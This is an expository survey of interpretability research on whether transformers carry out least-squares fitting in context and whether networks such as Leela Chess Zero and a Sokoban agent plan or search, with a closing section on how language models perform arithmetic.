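The network did well on inputs from the training subspace, but its error rose sharply on inputs from outside it. When Hill and colleagues blended the two kinds of input, the error grew steadily with the share from outside the subspace. Training for two or three times as long made no appreciable difference.

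One possible explanation is that the network fits a line by least squares but ignores the unfamiliar part of each input. To test this, Hill and colleagues removed that part and ran ordinary least squares on the remainder. The errors differed from the network's, so the unfamiliar part must affect the network in some other way.

In a second experiment, the training inputs filled all 20 dimensions, but the hidden weights came from a 10-dimensional subspace. The network again failed when the weights came from outside that subspace. Hill and colleagues also estimated the weights implied by such a network's predictions. On average, these had a length of 0.35 within the training subspace and only 0.04 at right angles to it, so the network behaved as if the hidden weights always lay in or near that subspace.

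Even on familiar inputs, the networks' error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares once there were enough examples to determine the answer. Hill and colleagues treat this as a more basic objection than the failures on new inputs. The error does rule out exact least squares. But the ridge regression they used for comparison also had a much higher error than least squares, because its penalty pulls the weights towards zero even without noise. Gradient descent that stops early would also leave an error, so we cannot tell from the size of the error which of these methods, if any, the networks resemble.

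Garg and colleagues' network has a squared error of 0.0006, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.4 per cent of the usual size of y. This may be accurate enough for prediction, but it is a large error for a procedure that is supposed to solve the equations exactly.

### A sign of unfamiliar inputs inside the network

Hill and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between familiar and unfamiliar lists. They recorded the activations just before the network's final output, one set for each x in a list, and calculated the directions in which these activations varied most. For familiar lists, two directions accounted for most of the variation, and they were almost the same for every list. For unfamiliar lists, the variation was spread over more directions, and the main ones changed from list to list. They call the stable pair of directions a spectral signature.

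They then defined a region that should contain 95 per cent of familiar lists, based on how closely each list's two main directions matched the usual pair. On average, it contained 94 per cent of new familiar lists but 19 per cent of lists from the perpendicular subspace. For a network trained on the whole space, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent respectively. The difference therefore depends on what the network trained on, not the lists themselves.

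Prediction error was also lower when the match to the usual directions was closer, so users could use the signature to detect when a network is working outside its range. The signature is much weaker evidence of how the network fits a line, because the final output is a single number and many procedures could gather their result into a few directions before producing it. Hill and colleagues have not yet worked out how the signature develops in training or how it depends on the different parts of the network.

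### Larger inputs and larger outputs

Changes of scale are useful because they affect the rival methods differently. When both x and y doubled in the three-example problem, gradient descent broke down but the direct formula still worked. But if only the y values double, gradient descent's guesses also double, to 2.8, 3.64 and 3.892, and approach the new slope of 4 as quickly as the old ones approached 2.

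Garg and colleagues scaled either the inputs or the hidden weights, which has the same effect on y. These were their network's errors with 40 examples:

| Scale factor | Inputs scaled | Hidden weights scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.0012 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.0008 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.0278 |

The network was much more sensitive to the scale of the inputs, as we would expect from an iterative method with step sizes suited to its training data. Such a method would converge slowly on small inputs and overshoot on large ones. GD++ has the same weakness. If the inputs in the two-direction example double, their squares add up to 40 and 8, and correcting with the same constant changes these to 40 and 2.88, which leaves the two directions less alike than before.

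However, neither column exactly fits an iterative method. Ordinary gradient descent that overshot at every step would usually produce errors far above 1, but the network's error was only 0.58 when the inputs were tripled. Tripling y would triple every guess an iterative method makes, so the squared error could increase at most ninefold, from 0.0006 to about 0.005, but the network's error was about five times that.

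Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, found a much larger discrepancy. They trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with five unknown weights, then made the weights, and therefore the outputs y, ten times larger. Least squares, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, gradient descent from zero and GD++ all give predictions proportional to y, so their squared error should rise by a factor of at most 100. The transformer's rose by a factor of about 100 million. Step sizes that suit only the training inputs can't explain this, because the inputs had not changed.

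Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is multiplication, which every version of least squares requires. They proved that a single layer of softmax attention cannot compute exact squares for all inputs, and so cannot multiply exactly either. Deeper networks can approximate multiplication, but in a separate test an eight-layer transformer still had a mean squared error of about 0.000001 when multiplying. A two-layer transformer reached an error a hundred times smaller when it only had to copy numbers or combine them with fixed weights.

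An approximation that works well over a familiar range can be inaccurate outside it. Suppose a component approximates squaring by joining the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) with straight lines. For an input of 2.5, it gives 6.5 instead of 6.25. If the last line continues beyond 3, then for an input of 10 it gives 44 instead of 100. A network that followed the steps of gradient descent but approximated multiplication in this way would do well on ordinary lists and fail badly on lists of larger numbers.

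Imprecise multiplication might also explain why extra layers eventually stop helping. If each layer carried out another step of gradient descent, the error should keep falling until it reached the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 64 layers. The error fell faster than gradient descent's at first, but it barely changed between 32 and 64 layers and never went below about 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reached an error about a million times smaller. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers do not learn standard numerical algorithms, but a transformer that ran gradient descent with inaccurate products could also stop improving before it reached that limit.

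Liu and colleagues then trained networks built from operations that can multiply exactly. With a more careful training procedure, a three-layer network learned to carry out one step of gradient descent, and applying it repeatedly reduced the error to about 10⁻¹³. Unfamiliar outputs also caused far fewer problems. The training target was the correct result of each gradient step, so networks of this type can learn the algorithm when the training specifies it. With standard training on the regression problem itself, the error fell only to about 10⁻⁵, so being able to represent the algorithm was not enough for the networks to learn it.

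### How varied the training has to be

Hill and colleagues' training data left out half the dimensions entirely, but most training sets have less extreme gaps. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) changed the variety of the training problems gradually. Each problem had ten inputs and a hidden weight vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. During training, the weight vectors came only from a cap of the sphere around a fixed point. The smallest cap extended 15 degrees from its centre, and the largest extended 180 degrees, covering the whole sphere.

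Networks trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including on weights almost opposite the central point. With noise, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

The threshold cap of 120 degrees covers about 94 per cent of the possible problems, rather than two-thirds, because most of a ten-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. The next smaller cap that Goddard and colleagues tried, at 105 degrees, covers about 78 per cent and was not enough. The networks did extrapolate to the last few per cent, which include the weights least like any seen in training, but only after training on most of the range.

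The number of different sets of weights used in training also mattered. In another experiment, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on 4 to 2,048 sets from caps of different sizes. Networks trained on too few sets handled those sets but not new ones from the same cap. With more sets from a narrow cap, networks could handle the rest of that cap, but only those trained on many sets from a wide cap also succeeded outside it. Garg and colleagues, who drew weights from the whole space, found that 10,000 sets were enough to bring the error close to that of their original network.

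Below the threshold, a specialised network can beat least squares. Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees were more accurate inside the cap when there were only a few examples. They have an advantage because the cap limits which weights are possible. With a 15-degree cap, a predictor that ignored the examples and always used the weights at the centre would have an average squared error of at most 0.07. Least squares doesn't use this limit, and its average error is still 0.10 with nine examples and ten unknown weights. With ten examples its error is zero, and the specialised network's advantage disappears. With long lists of examples, the network trained on the 15-degree cap did worse than least squares.

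Garg and colleagues had seen a similar advantage when they trained a network on rules in which only 3 of the 20 weights were non-zero. With 10 examples, the network's error was 0.09, whereas the ordinary least-squares solution with the smallest weights would have an error of about 0.5. The network nearly matched Lasso, a method designed for rules with few non-zero weights. A network that faithfully follows least squares cannot be more accurate than least squares, so a better result is evidence against the claim that the network uses it, just as a worse result is.

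The networks above the threshold are more puzzling. A predictor that made the best possible use of its training data would assign zero probability to weights outside the cap. For a 120-degree cap and hidden weights 175 degrees from the centre, it could do no better than predict as if the nearest weights in the cap were correct, which would leave an average squared error of about 0.85. The networks' error there was far lower. They had learned a more general rule than their training required, which fits the idea that learners sometimes learn a single rule rather than a collection of special cases. Ignoring the boundary would have increased training error only slightly in any case, since so little of the sphere lay outside the cap.

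### What the failures refute

The claim that a transformer uses least squares on every input is false for the networks researchers have tested. Hill and colleagues go further and argue that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot account for how these networks generalise. Supporters of the earlier claims could accept every result and still argue that a network may use such a method over a limited range of inputs.

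This reply is worth taking seriously, partly because Hill and colleagues tested new networks with unusual training. Garg and colleagues' original network was trained on inputs and weights in all 20 dimensions, so no direction was new to it. The subspace experiments show that training a transformer on linear problems does not always produce a general procedure for fitting lines. The relevant evidence about the original network is its limited precision and its sensitivity to scale.

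Ordinary least squares may also have been the wrong method for the network trained on restricted weights to learn. After 10 examples, a method restricted to the correct 10-dimensional subspace could work out the weights exactly. Ordinary least squares, which has to solve for 20 unknowns, would on average still have half the error of always answering zero. When Hill and colleagues trained networks on weights from subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, the error levelled off after about 5, 10 and 15 examples respectively, so the networks had evidently learned to use the restriction. They could do well in training only by relying on it, and the later test violated it.

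Restricting the inputs can also leave some of the network's first-layer weights untrained. Suppose one of the 20 numbers in x is always zero during training. Gradient descent corrects each first-layer weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so the weights that multiply this one keep their random starting values. If the number is not zero in a test, those weights pass meaningless values to every later layer. Even a perfect least-squares procedure in the later layers would then give wrong answers. This argument applies only approximately to Hill and colleagues' network, because their subspace did not line up with individual numbers and their training program used a more complicated rule for correcting weights.

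The network might also run a preconditioned method, which uses different step sizes in different directions. If the step sizes were stored in its weights, training would adjust them only for directions that occurred in the training inputs. The simplest version has step sizes of zero in all the unfamiliar directions, and would eventually give the same answers as least squares applied to inputs with the unfamiliar part removed. Hill and colleagues' comparison counts against that version, but does not exclude one in which the untrained step sizes have arbitrary values.

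These replies save the claim only by making it more specific, and they could save it too easily. If a researcher could exclude every input on which the network fails, "it uses least squares within its range" would just restate that the outputs match. We still say that a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds, even though it can't show a nine-digit total, because we know what its circuits do and could have predicted where they would fail. Similarly, a claim that a network uses least squares over a limited range should describe steps from which we could predict that limit.

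The single layer studied by von Oswald and colleagues meets this standard. Their construction takes one gradient step, with a step size suited to the training range. It therefore predicts how error should grow as the range widens, and the trained layer's error grew that way. For the 12-layer softmax networks, none of these studies gives a set of steps that predicts both the error of 0.58 for tripled inputs and the much smaller error for tripled weights. A modified gradient method with approximate multiplication would be a reasonable hypothesis, but researchers would have to specify the approximation before the method could predict these errors so exactly.

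Least squares therefore describes the outputs of Garg and colleagues' network well on familiar lists and under some changes, but the evidence that the network carries out least squares internally is weak. More tests with unfamiliar inputs could show where the two agree, but a failure could still come from how the network reads the inputs, its step sizes or its multiplication. Researchers could learn more by changing the quantities inside the network. If a 16-layer transformer uses the weights that Akyürek and colleagues could read at around layer 12, replacing them with the weights from another list should make it predict y by the other list's rule.

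## Search: telling planning from learned habits

A system that has learned what a search would choose can make the same choices without generating or evaluating any candidates.

Planning and a learned habit can produce the same winning moves, as in a simple game where two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile and whoever takes the last counter wins. With 14 counters left, the game can continue in 3,136 different ways. A program that examines all of them will take two counters, and so will a player who follows the rule "leave a multiple of four" without considering the other player's reply. Every winnable position has exactly one winning move, and both methods find it.

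The two methods choose different moves when the rules change. If players may take up to four counters, the best move from 14 is to take four. If the original limit stays but taking the last counter loses, the best move is to take one. A program that takes the rules as input adjusts at once, while the player keeps taking two. But a player with a slightly more general rule would also find the best move after the first change. This player divides the number of counters by one more than the limit and takes the remainder, which is 2 in the original game and 4 in the new one.

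The same question arises in chess on a larger scale. Chess programs traditionally examine enormous numbers of continuations. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, instead trained a transformer on evaluations from Stockfish, a program that does search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, describe the transformer's strength as arguably approaching grandmaster level. There are far too many chess positions to store in a table, so the network must have learned something that carries over to new ones. It may have learned a large collection of rules about patterns on the board. It may also have learned a kind of search, because "without search" in Ruoss and colleagues' title rules out only a search program outside the network.

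### What counts as search

In 2022, two writers on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI, disagreed about whether training tends to produce networks that search. Much of their disagreement was about what "search" means.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) defined search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one, and considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. His standard examples of search are gradient descent and A*, a route-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first, and his standard example of something that does not search is a thermostat. He argued that search appeals to programmers because a short program can do it, but that a network has only a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory for each answer, so every candidate it evaluates uses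 capacity that could have gone into a better rule. He made an exception for tasks such as random mazes, which offer few shortcuts.

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, objected that people rarely plan by listing whole plans and rejecting the bad ones. Someone who needs groceries first looks for a free slot in the calendar, because time is scarce, then picks a shop near wherever they will be. A program that plans a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle solves smaller problems on the way, such as how to reach Sacramento, and can use the same procedure for each. Wentworth therefore defined general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs, as a procedure that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He expected varied training to favour such a procedure because one general procedure takes up less room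 than many specialised ones. Vendrov replied that the post had moved him substantially towards expecting something like the A* search algorithm inside trained systems.

In the comments on his post, Vendrov pointed out that the broader definition seems to include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a set of equations directly, without trying out possible answers. Another commenter thought it would also include lookup tables. Wentworth replied that methods for a small number of problems don't count, because search is about solving problems in general. Commenting on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut discussed least squares, where matrix inversion takes any suitable set of examples and returns the best weights. Sourbut would call this a powerful heuristic, not search proper. He thinks search requires a step that proposes something and a step that evaluates it, although a skilled problem-solver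 may need only one proposal.

The two definitions can disagree in either direction:

| Procedure | Evaluates many candidates | Accepts a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rule "leave a multiple of four" | No | No |
| Solving the least-squares equations directly | No | New data, but always the same kind of problem |
| Examining every continuation, with a fixed winning condition | Yes | No |
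| Examining every continuation, with any winning condition | Yes | Yes, within this game |

Wentworth's and Vendrov's definitions of search also call for different evidence. Changing a system's goal tests whether it has a procedure of Wentworth's kind, but even a perfect response does not show that the system compared candidates. To establish that, researchers have to find the candidates and show that the system's evaluation of them affects its choice. The definition used here is closer to Vendrov's, so it needs the second kind of evidence.

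### A reward after a rare event

Psychologists usually ask the related but narrower question of whether a person or animal chooses actions by predicting their consequences. A *model-free* learner strengthens whatever action came before a reward, and so forms habits. A *model-based* learner, or planner, knows what each action tends to lead to and values the action accordingly. In most situations both choose the same action.

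In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task to separate planning from learned habits. On each trial, a participant first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to state a 70 per cent of the time (a common transition) and to state b the other 30 per cent (a rare one). Option B has the reverse percentages. In the state they reach, participants choose again between two options, each with its own chance of a small payment. These chances drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

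The informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. To simplify, suppose that there is no second choice, that all values start at 0.5, and that a reward moves a value halfway to 1. A participant chooses A, unexpectedly lands in state b and gets a reward. A habit learner raises the value of A to 0.75 and will probably choose it again. A planner raises the value of state b to 0.75 and works out what each option is now worth:

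value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner should therefore switch to B, the option that did not produce the reward, because it is the better way to reach state b. The same reasoning gives a prediction for each kind of trial:

| Previous trial | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
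| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials, and the group showed both patterns. Reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The effect of reward was positive for 14 people and its interaction with transition type was positive for 10, with seven people showing both. In a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 61 per cent for habit and 39 per cent for planning. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the signal from the ventral striatum, an area researchers had associated with habit learning. The planner's values contributed more to this signal in people whose choices looked more like planning.

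These results are strong evidence against the simple habit learner, which ignores transitions. Whether they are evidence for planning depends on what other strategies could produce the planner's column in the table. The scans do little to settle this, because a brain area could carry the values a planner would compute even if the brain obtained them another way.

### Habits that look like plans

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several such strategies. In the original task, a habit learner with the best possible settings earned a reward on 55.8 per cent of trials and a planner on 55.7 per cent, against 50 per cent for choosing at random. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also reports simulations in which planning brings no advantage in this task. There is therefore no reason to expect that adapting to the task will lead a subject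 to plan, and animals in particular may not.

Akam and colleagues therefore studied a version with clearer differences. The common transition occurs on 80 per cent of trials, there is no second choice, and one state pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The states swap these rates every 50 trials. The planner earns a reward on 64.9 per cent of trials and the simple habit learner on 59.4 per cent.

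In the new version, the simple habit learner unexpectedly produced part of the planner's pattern, although its learning took no account of transitions. This happened because of preferences it had learned on earlier trials. Choosing the option that usually leads to the better state results in a rare transition and no reward in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of trials, compared with only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent for the other option. A learner that gets this result has therefore probably made the correct choice, and a learner that makes the correct choice usually has a strong preference for it already. One unrewarded trial doesn't overturn this preference, so the learner repeats the choice, as a planner would. Akam and colleagues showed that researchers can remove the false signal by including in their analysis whether each choice was correct.

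Two other strategies are harder to exclude. The first, which Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue", treats the last outcome as a signal for what to do next:

- After a reward in state a, choose A.
- After a reward in state b, choose B.
- After no reward in state a, choose B.
- After no reward in state b, choose A.

A learner can acquire these four habits by trial and error, since each brings more reward in the long run. Someone who follows them will switch to B after choosing A and being rewarded in state b, as the planner does, but without predicting where B leads. Researchers can still detect this strategy, because it depends only on the last trial, whereas a planner's values reflect many earlier ones.

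The second strategy, "latent-state", removes that difference too. It keeps a running estimate of which state is currently more likely to give a reward and has a fixed habit for each case. If the two possibilities start equally likely, one reward in state b makes b four times as likely as the other state to be the better one, and a second reward makes it 16 times as likely. (The strategy also allows for a small chance that the states have swapped.) In the simulations it collected about as many rewards as the planner and responded to past trials in almost the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting both models to the choices, but they had 100,000 simulated trials for each strategy, compared with about 200 trials per person in the original experiment.

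Akam and colleagues think it unlikely that Daw and colleagues' participants were following habits, because learning that a reward in state b is a good sign for B takes many reversals, and experimenters usually explain the task's structure to people beforehand. The risk of mistaking habit for planning is greater with animals, which train for much longer and receive no explanation. It may also arise with people after long practice. In one study, extended training made people's apparently model-based choices resistant to a distracting second task. Akam and colleagues suggest that these people may have replaced planning with a latent-state habit.

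They propose three remedies. Researchers can limit training, although this leaves them with little data. They can look for the difference in brain recordings. Or they can change the task so that the transitions also reverse occasionally, with A then leading mostly to state b. A reward in state b is then sometimes a reason to choose B and sometimes a reason to choose A, so none of the four simple habits works in the long run. A planner only has to update its knowledge of where A and B lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) reports an experiment with such reversals. A habit-like strategy could still succeed by tracking both the better state and the current transitions, with a habit for each combination, but it would be much more complicated to learn.

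### Future moves inside a chess network

Researchers can look for the predicted consequences directly inside a neural network. Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a search program. They removed the search program and studied only the network that proposes moves. This network processes a position in a single pass through 15 layers and assigns a probability to every legal move. It was trained to match the results of searches, so it has learned what a search would choose. Without the search program, it still reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

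Jenner and colleagues focused on positions where simple rules were likely to fail. Out of 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then delivers checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They wanted to know whether the network already contains information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

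The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, which made three tests possible.

First, they trained a probe to read off where the third move would land (h4 in the example). It was right 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

They then carried out interchange interventions. They altered each position slightly, for example by adding a piece, in a way that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version, and copied the activations of one square at a time from the altered position into the original. In layer 10, doing this to the square of the third move reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. The same calculation gives a fall to about 37 per cent for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square of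 the first move.

Finally, Jenner and colleagues blocked particular connections. One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting the one relevant number in its attention pattern to zero had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the effect was large enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. Stopping the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the square of the third move had an effect at least this large in 60 per cent of puzzles.

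The probe alone would be weak evidence. A network that had learned to recognise this type of checkmate might register h4 simply as part of the pattern. The last result is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that the network uses the rook's position on h4 to work out what the rook would attack from there. A large set of rules about rooks and kings might have the same effect, but they would have to apply to a rook that has not yet moved to h4.

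This is evidence of look-ahead but does not establish search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with others. They also chose positions that favour look-ahead, and their results were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the square of the first move. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and reports that the same network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. These results are closer to search, but the network could represent several sequences without choosing between them according to where they lead.

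### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a reason to doubt that look-ahead always decides the move. To see which move the network would play if it stopped early, they switched off the contributions of all layers after a certain point and read the output. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The network could in some sense work out the winning idea, since it played the rest of the line correctly once the first move had been made for it.

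They then repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. A probe could read off the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles, and cutting the same single connection made the correct move less likely. The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles, but something later in the network overrode the result.

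Sandmann and colleagues think this was a learned preference for safety. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves giving up material, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. To test the explanation, they shifted the activations in layer 13 in a direction that made the network less responsive to the opponent's threats. This recovered 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. But in a general set of puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore moves the network had already found. It also caused some new mistakes.

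The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Even a very short search, in which a program tried both moves and compared the estimates, would therefore have corrected nearly all of these errors. Any comparison of consequences the network makes in a single pass is less reliable than such a search. A wrong move doesn't show that a system failed to look ahead, because it may have looked ahead without acting on the result.

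### Plans for pushing boxes

Evidence that a network revises its plans comes mainly from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that does well at Sokoban without a built-in model of how the game works. The network is recurrent, so it can process the same position several times before it moves. It performs better with extra time, which made researchers suspect that it plans.

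In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this type on levels with four boxes in an eight-by-eight grid. They count a system as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

For the first requirement, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the next box would leave it. Either answer could be "never". The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the picture of the board, even though each probe received only the activations for a single square. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

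The evidence for the second requirement is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples. In some, the routes grow forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and several grow at the same time. In others, the network marks a short route that is blocked and then replaces it with a longer one, or reassigns a box to a different target. These changes look like evaluation, but Bush and colleagues did not measure how often they happen or show that the network rejects a plan because of its predicted result.

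In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a recurrent Sokoban network and found part of the missing mechanism. The network has groups of activations that each represent pushing a box in one direction. The weights connecting these groups encode how a push changes the box's position, so the activation for a push on one square produces the activation for the next push on the following square. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, which allows another route to replace it.

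This account describes steps, and it explains why the routes in Bush and colleagues' examples grow and change as they do. The steps fit the definition of search fairly well, since the network generates a route, detects that it fails and tries another. It is less clear that the network compares two working routes and keeps the better one. The procedure is also narrow by Wentworth's standard, because it accepts any arrangement of walls, boxes and targets but only one kind of goal.

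### Extra time, changed goals and edited plans

Researchers who suspect that a system searches tend to rely on three observations, and a system that doesn't search could imitate each of them.

**Extra computing time improves the answer.** A searcher can use the time to examine more candidates. The full Leela engine, for example, solves the forgotten puzzles if it has enough time to search. This test doesn't apply to the network alone, because it always uses 15 layers. When Bush and colleagues made their Sokoban network stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of processing, the routes they decoded more accurately predicted what it later did. Among 50 versions saved during training, those that gained most from extra time tended to be the ones whose routes the probes could decode best.

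But time also helps systems that do not compare plans. If each part of a network communicates mainly with neighbouring squares, information about a distant wall may take several rounds to arrive, and a fixed rule will give better answers once it has. In line fitting, gradient descent gets closer to the best slope with every step. Vendrov would call that a search too, but it improves a single estimate and does not choose between alternatives. Bush and colleagues' result is more informative than a higher score alone because it shows that a route is being improved.

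**The system responds immediately to a changed goal or map.** The traditional test with animals is outcome devaluation, which Akam and colleagues describe. An animal learns to press one lever for one flavour of food and a second lever for another. The experimenter then makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and lets the animal press the levers without delivering any food. An animal that knows what each lever produces should avoid the lever for the devalued flavour from the start. An animal that has only learned that pressing brings food should press both as before.

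An animal could pass this test with a store of long-run predictions, known as a successor representation. Suppose it has learned that turning left at the entrance to a maze leads to food 90 per cent of the time and water 10 per cent, and that turning right does the reverse. When it is hungry, left is worth more. When it becomes thirsty, it can multiply the stored figures by the new values of food and water and turn right without working through the route. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) uses this idea to explain how a mechanism associated with habits could produce responses to devaluation.

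Stored predictions are less able to handle a changed map. If the animal discovers, deep inside the maze, that the passages to food and water have been swapped, a planner can use this at the entrance on the next run. The simplest kind of stored prediction stays wrong until the animal has travelled the whole route again. Both systems compare the two turns, but only the planner works out their consequences when it chooses. Akam and colleagues suggest thinking of model-based and model-free learning as a spectrum.

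The change also has to be new to the system. Bush and colleagues show examples in which their network adapts its routes when walls appear or disappear, or when a level contains extra boxes. The wall changes are limited evidence of planning, because the network sees the whole board at every step and trained on a huge variety of layouts. A rule that maps each board to a move would treat the altered board as one more layout. The extra boxes are a better test because no training level had that many.

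**Editing an internal plan changes what the system does.** Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, and tried to make the network take the long one. At every step, they added the activation pattern for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long route until the network followed it. An edit counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size instead.

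| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, decoded patterns | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random patterns | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, decoded patterns | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one pattern to another, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the short route in any way. The decoded patterns still did much better in every layer.

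A system without search could react to such edits if the activations it uses to choose its next move also happen to predict later moves. Adding "never" to a square might then only discourage the network from stepping there. This doesn't easily explain how the network completed the long route, because the edit specified only the route's first direction. The network might have retrieved a stored route that begins in that direction, but it would need a suitable route for each of the many possible layouts. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the weights extend a route one square at a time, so the network doesn't need such a store.

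## Calculators: what interventions inside language models show

Language models can often add without using a calculator program. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three models all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. The models had to produce the answer straight after the equals sign, so they could not write down intermediate steps.

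At least four mechanisms could produce such answers. For 17 + 6, they would work like this:

- **Column addition.** The model adds 7 and 6, keeps the 3 and carries the 1 to the tens.
- **Recall.** The model retrieves 23 as the stored answer to "17 + 6".
- **Partial rules.** Many simple rules each favour some answers, such as odd numbers or numbers between 20 and 30, and 23 receives the most support.
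- **A circular code.** The model represents each number by its positions on several circles, like the hands of several clocks, and adds by turning them.

All four give 23, so a correct answer does not distinguish them. Researchers have therefore changed activations inside the models, much as Bush and colleagues edited the routes in their Sokoban network.

The form in which these models receive numbers makes column addition less likely. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens, and in all three models any number up to at least 361 is a single token. The models receive 17 as one token rather than as a 1 followed by a 7, so they would have to recover the digits before they could add in columns.

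### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of four language models that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They performed interchange interventions on one component at a time, using pairs of problems such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

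In Llama 3 8B, only a few attention heads mattered for arithmetic. They copied information about the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, where the model produces its answer. Most of the remaining computation took place in neurons, simple units in the layers between the attention layers. From about the middle of the model onwards, these neurons raised the score of the correct answer.

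When Nikankin and colleagues kept only the important components and set all others to their average activations, the resulting model was 96 per cent "faithful" to the full model. This figure compares the correct answer's score with the highest score of any answer. Because the correct answer can score close to the highest without being the highest, the figure does not mean that 96 per cent of answers were correct.

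They then examined single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for a high faithfulness score. One neuron in layer 24 became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. One such neuron cannot determine the answer, but several together can. For example, a second neuron might raise the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Between 150 and 180, the numbers ending in 8 are 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 leaves that remainder, so it would get the highest score.

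Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more, as we would expect if the rules work together.

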